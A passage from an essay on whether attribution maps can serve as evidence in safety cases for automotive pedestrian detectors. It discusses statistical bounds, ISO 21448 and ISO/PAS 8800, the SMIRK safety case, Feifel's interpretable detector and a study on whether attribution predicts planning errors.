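|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 90% | 0.47 (missed) |
| Nearby | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.57 (found) |

The detector misses the distant pedestrian in the road, even though that pedestrian has the more reassuring map. Galdi and Giot found a similar mismatch in a real detector, between the body parts its maps highlighted and those most needed for detection. Changing the image, for example by painting out the dog beside the frisbee, tests this premise without relying on a map.

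### What 300 clean maps can show

Suppose engineers inspect 300 maps and find no sign that the detector relied on anything outside the pedestrian. Let r be the share of all detections that do rely on the surroundings, and d the chance that a reviewer looking at the map of such a detection would notice. If the maps are independent and there are no false alarms, the chance of finding nothing in n maps is (1 − rd)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

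upper bound on r = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

With n = 300, the numerator is 0.0099.

| Chance that the map reveals the reliance | Upper bound on the share of detections that rely on the surroundings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | No bound |

A safety case that reports "less than 1 per cent" therefore assumes that the maps never miss a shortcut. Inspecting more maps helps only if d is above zero, and the engineers still need to know d to calculate the bound. If d is 50 per cent, they would need about 6,000 clean maps to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. At 70 seconds each, D-RISE would take nearly five days to make them.

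The maps must also be independent, and maps from consecutive video frames are not. If the 300 maps come from 30 drives and the ten from each drive show much the same scene, they provide about as much evidence as 30 independent maps. The bound then rises to 9.5 per cent if the maps are perfect and 19 per cent if they reveal half the cases.

The rate can be low overall but high among the people most at risk. If 2 per cent of the 300 pedestrians are in the road, the engineers have only six relevant maps. If all six are clean, the upper bound on the rate for pedestrians in the road is 39 per cent, even if d is 100 per cent. For reliance on the pavement, d is zero in those six images, because there is no pavement to highlight.

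Engineers could estimate d by training a copy of the detector with a planted cue and confirming that the copy depends on it. They would then give reviewers the copy's maps mixed with those of a normal detector. If the reviewers identified the cue in 40 of the copy's 50 maps, d would be about 0.8 for that cue. Because d would probably be lower for kerbs and shadows, the planted cues should resemble the shortcuts that the safety case is meant to exclude.

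The reviewers also need a rule for what counts as a clean map. Most maps have some brightness outside the box, so the rule needs a threshold. A more tolerant threshold makes clean maps more common and d smaller. The engineers should therefore fix the threshold before estimating d and use the same one for the 300 maps.

### What standards and assurance guidance ask for

Even a tight bound on r would not say how often the detector misses people, which is what the main automotive standards are concerned with. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but a component is not good enough for the situation. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that the standard requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal. He defines the measured failure rate as

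λ = inputs that meet the assumptions but produce an unacceptable output / all inputs that meet the assumptions

The system passes if 1 − λ exceeds the criterion. The assumptions describe where and how the system will operate. The definition of an acceptable output has to be much more specific than "detect a pedestrian in the road". For example, it has to set limits on how far away and how well hidden the pedestrian may be, and on how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate.

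The test result depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians on pavements and 30 per cent of those in the road. If 2 per cent of the test pedestrians are in the road, the measured failure rate is 1.6 per cent. If the car operates where 10 per cent are in the road, the same detector misses 3.9 per cent of pedestrians. Burton acknowledges that nobody can fully know the real mix, so testing alone is typically not enough.

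He divides the evidence for a safety case into four categories: direct measurement of the failure rate, evaluation of weaknesses in the model, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures taken during design. Attribution maps, which he calls heat maps, belong to the second category, alongside tests of robustness and of how errors are distributed. He warns that such methods "may not necessarily directly measure properties that could lead to errors", but says they can increase confidence in other analyses. His example is using heat maps to find out why the model failed on particular inputs. In its sentence, the manufacturer does the opposite, using maps of successful detections to argue that other detections will succeed.

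Burton also requires an argument that whatever the engineers measure in the model correlates with the failures that remain. For an attribution map, the engineers would have to show that detections with more importance outside the bounding box are more likely to fail when the surroundings change.

In his example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives, but they can also cause the detector to miss a person in the road. Missing a person is more serious, since Burton notes that there may be no effective way to catch such misses during operation.

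*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows how different an attribution map is from the quantities that a vehicle's safety case needs. Its template starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors. It splits this limit among hazardous situations, then bounds how often each situation occurs, how often the damaging pattern of errors occurs, and how often the two lead to a crash. One such pattern is missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of the frames of a drive. Engineers can estimate how often such a pattern occurs by testing, but they can't derive it from the share of a map that falls inside a box.

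ISO has since published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. According to its scope, it describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, but it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. It is therefore unlikely to specify how much of an attribution map should fall on a pedestrian. It may also change soon, as ISO moved it in February 2026 to stage 90.92, the code for a document due for revision.

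Guidance outside the standards is more favourable to explanations. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* describes interpretability as one way to provide assurance and points out that projects need it for different reasons. One project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal purposes, while another must avoid any accident and needs to predict what the model will do. A map of the frame before a collision might help explain an accident. The manufacturer's claim about pedestrians in the road requires prediction, for which the evidence for maps is much weaker.

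*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument structure for interpretability in safety-critical systems. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also places explanation methods within a safety argument, and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient on their own.

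Few safety cases seem to use attribution maps. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases for AI of all kinds in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They list only six as core examples of "mechanistic" evidence, which includes attribution and other ways of explaining a model's behaviour, compared with about 40 for tests of behaviour. They also found that many safety cases lack information on whether their evidence is independent, recent, reproducible or broad enough. To provide this information for attribution maps, engineers would need to record at least the method, the layer, the scaling, how they chose the images, and which version of the detector they mapped.

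### SMIRK, a safety case without explanations

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its machine learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed AMLAS, a University of York process whose six stages cover the scope of the safety case, requirements, data, training, verification of the model and its integration into the vehicle. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

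None of this requires the detector to justify its outputs. Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs" and refer readers to a review of explanation techniques for driving. They use "interpretability" to mean how much sense a model makes to a human observer. For SMIRK, that observer is the person assessing the safety argument.

SMIRK shows that engineers can complete a recognised assurance process for a pedestrian detector without explaining its individual detections. It is weaker evidence that explanations are unnecessary on real roads. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the system to a very small range of simulated driving conditions, and even then the safety case became large.

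The process may not catch a shortcut either. AMLAS requires verification images that had no influence on training, but if the simulator nearly always put pedestrians on one kind of surface, a detector that relied on that surface would still pass. Borg and colleagues report that a simulator particularly limits the validity of negative examples, those without pedestrians. These examples would be needed to reveal a detector that reports a person wherever there is pavement.

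SMIRK also relies on a check for unusual inputs. Burton describes safeguards that suppress a model's output when the input looks unlike the training data. If the training data contained few people in the road, such a safeguard could suppress a correct detection of a person there, so engineers should test the detector and the safeguard together.

A simulator makes it easy to check a map's prediction. Engineers can move the same pedestrian from the pavement to the road, with the same pose and lighting and no cut-and-paste edges, and see whether the detector still triggers braking. Borg and colleagues already test the whole braking system as well as the detector, because testing the detector alone misses many safety violations. Adding maps to such a test would show whether the pedestrians the car fails to avoid are those whose maps place more importance on the pavement.

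### Feifel's pedestrian detector with built-in body parts

In his doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) makes the explanation part of the detector instead of adding one after training. The thesis does not cover methods that explain a finished network. Feifel considers saliency maps too limited to make a network interpretable as a whole, but he accepts that such methods can help people understand one.

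One of his detectors identifies body parts as well as pedestrians. At each position in its activation grid, it has a list of features z, which it compares with a stored list x for each body part:

distance = Σₖ (zₖ − xₖ)²

Suppose there are only two features, with z = (0.8, 0.1) at one position. If the stored values are (0.9, 0.2) for a leg and (0.2, 0.7) for an arm, the squared distances are 0.02 and 0.72, so the detector identifies a leg. Training moves the features of the same body part closer together and those of different parts further apart. Feifel proposes "assurance metrics" to measure the effects of this structure and uses them as evidence.

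His safety argument starts from the goal that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers failures to detect pedestrians who are clearly visible and close enough to matter. Another covers weaknesses in the network, including its lack of interpretability. He calls the argument initial and leaves robustness, uncertainty and some types of detection error for later work.

The branch about missed pedestrians is useful whatever one thinks of interpretability. Feifel sorts pedestrians into foreground, background and far background, based on braking distances at different speeds. The usual benchmark counts everyone taller than 50 pixels and no more than 35 per cent hidden, regardless of how close they are to the car's path. Engineers who review attribution maps could use Feifel's categories to sample more from the foreground, where missing a pedestrian is most dangerous.

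A detector could satisfy the interpretability branch of the safety case and still rely on a shortcut. The features at one position describe a patch of the image, which may include the ground beneath a leg. If nearly every leg in the training images stands on a pavement, the stored features for "leg" may partly describe the pavement, and still be close together and far from those for "arm". The detector could then score very well on the metrics but fail to recognise legs on asphalt. Schwalbe and colleagues found the same problem in concepts learned from a network's activations. Measuring the distances again for people in the road would be a good test.

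Feifel also shows an image in which scattered black and white pixels make a standard detector miss the pedestrian directly in front of the car. One of his interpretable detectors, which he had also adapted from synthetic to real images, finds the pedestrian despite the noise. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from changing the image and observing how the detector responds. But it is one example, and the two detectors differ in both training and interpretability, so it doesn't show which difference helped.

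According to Feifel, existing safety standards do not require a neural network to be interpretable. He means the older standards, since he describes ISO/PAS 8800 as still under development, although ISO had published it a year before he defended his thesis. He argues for interpretability on the grounds that engineers cannot reliably eliminate errors whose causes they don't understand. That is a good reason to investigate causes, but a safety case still needs evidence that the errors have become rare enough.

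### When attribution predicted planning errors

Researchers can test directly for the correlation with failures that Burton demands. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so for driving planners, which are networks that turn images from six cameras into a path for the car. They asked whether the pattern of an attribution map could predict how bad the path would be.

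They made the maps by searching for regions where the planner produces the same path if it sees only those regions and a different path if they are hidden. The maps give these regions high importance. They then reduced each set of maps to three numbers. Entropy measures how widely importance is spread over all six images, spatial variance measures how widely it is spread within each image, and a Gini coefficient measures how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. They expected concentrated maps to be a warning sign, because a planner that depends on one small region may fail when something covers it.

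Yang and colleagues tested three planners on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The three numbers together had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took. They predicted collisions better. Given one plan that would hit an obstacle and one that wouldn't, the colliding plan was ranked as riskier about 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

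Crowded scenes could explain this, since they may affect both the maps and the risk. Yang and colleagues tested this by trying to predict collisions from the number and arrangement of visible objects, and got only 55 to 64 per cent. They also fitted the map-based prediction on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested it on the rest, where the result stayed at about 77 per cent. Replacing their maps with RISE maps reduced it to between 64 and 73 per cent, depending on the planner. RISE also had worse insertion and deletion scores for every planner, so their maps may have been more useful because they were more faithful, although a comparison of two methods can't establish that.

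The prediction is too weak to clear a particular plan as safe. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 10 per cent of held-out samples with the highest predicted path error, they caught 40 to 42 per cent of the tenth with the highest actual error. That is about four times the rate expected by chance, but it misses more than half of the worst plans, and more than half of the flags are wrong. The maps took about 3 to 21 minutes per sample, so the method is too slow to give warnings while the car is moving.

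The "collisions" are also overlaps between a planned path and an obstacle in a recording. The planners weren't driving, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have corrected the path a moment later.

For pedestrian detection, the more important limitation is that the three numbers don't measure whether importance lies on an object or its surroundings. A map concentrated on one pedestrian would support the manufacturer's safety case for a detector, but Yang and colleagues would treat the same concentration in a planner as a sign of risk. Both readings are plausible, and only a comparison with outcomes can show which holds for a given system. The best indicator also varied between planners. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.29 with path error for BridgeAD but only 0.04 for GenAD, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the validation for its own network.

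An equivalent study for detectors would measure how much of each map lies outside the pedestrian, then move the same pedestrian to new surroundings and count the misses. It would need to control for the pedestrian's size, contrast and original confidence, because small or faint pedestrians may both produce scattered maps and be missed more often. If the maps still predicted misses in scenes that the engineers had not used to fit the prediction, the result would support the premise that importance on the pedestrian means safer behaviour elsewhere.

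### Supporting evidence or only a source of hypotheses

Supporters of maps as evidence can argue that a safety case never rests on one item. Burton says that no category of evidence is typically sufficient alone, and that each should strengthen the assumptions behind the others. A detector that passes its road tests and has clean maps seems more likely to be safe than one that passes the same tests but whose maps highlight the pavement. Gradient maps also take little enough computation that engineers can make them for every detection, whereas they can edit only some of the scenes and may introduce artefacts when they do.

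A clean map is evidence that the detector doesn't rely on the pavement only to the extent that the map would have been less likely if it did. If a method produces clean maps for nearly every detector, adding them to the safety case doesn't strengthen it. They may even make reviewers overconfident, since a silhouette highlighted in red looks like direct proof.

On the stricter view, engineers should use maps only to decide what to test. If a map highlights the pavement, they replace the pavement in the images, count the detector's misses, and report that number in the safety case. A misleading map then leads to one wasted test. This use also fits the ISO 21448 process, which Borg and colleagues describe as including a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, so that engineers can deal with them as known ones. For example, a map that highlights a kerb could give someone the idea of testing the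 detector on pedestrians away from kerbs.

The stricter view also has a drawback, because a clean map gives engineers nothing to test. A team that changes only what its maps highlight would never discover a shortcut that the maps miss. Engineers therefore also need tests that don't depend on maps, such as swapping whole backgrounds, and a list of whatever nearly always appears with pedestrians in the training images.

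Both positions call for a test when a map is bright outside the box, but they differ over clean maps. The stricter view is the better default, because nobody can say how much weight clean maps deserve until the manufacturer has measured how often its maps reveal realistic planted cues and shown that the maps predict misses in new scenes. After that, the manufacturer could reasonably give clean maps some weight.

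The manufacturer could then replace its sentence with one that an assessor can check: "The maps highlighted the pavement, so we moved 2,000 pedestrians from the pavement to the road, and the share we missed rose from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent." The figures are invented, but a claim like this gives the assessor a failure rate to compare with the acceptance criterion, and it would hold even if the map had been wrong.
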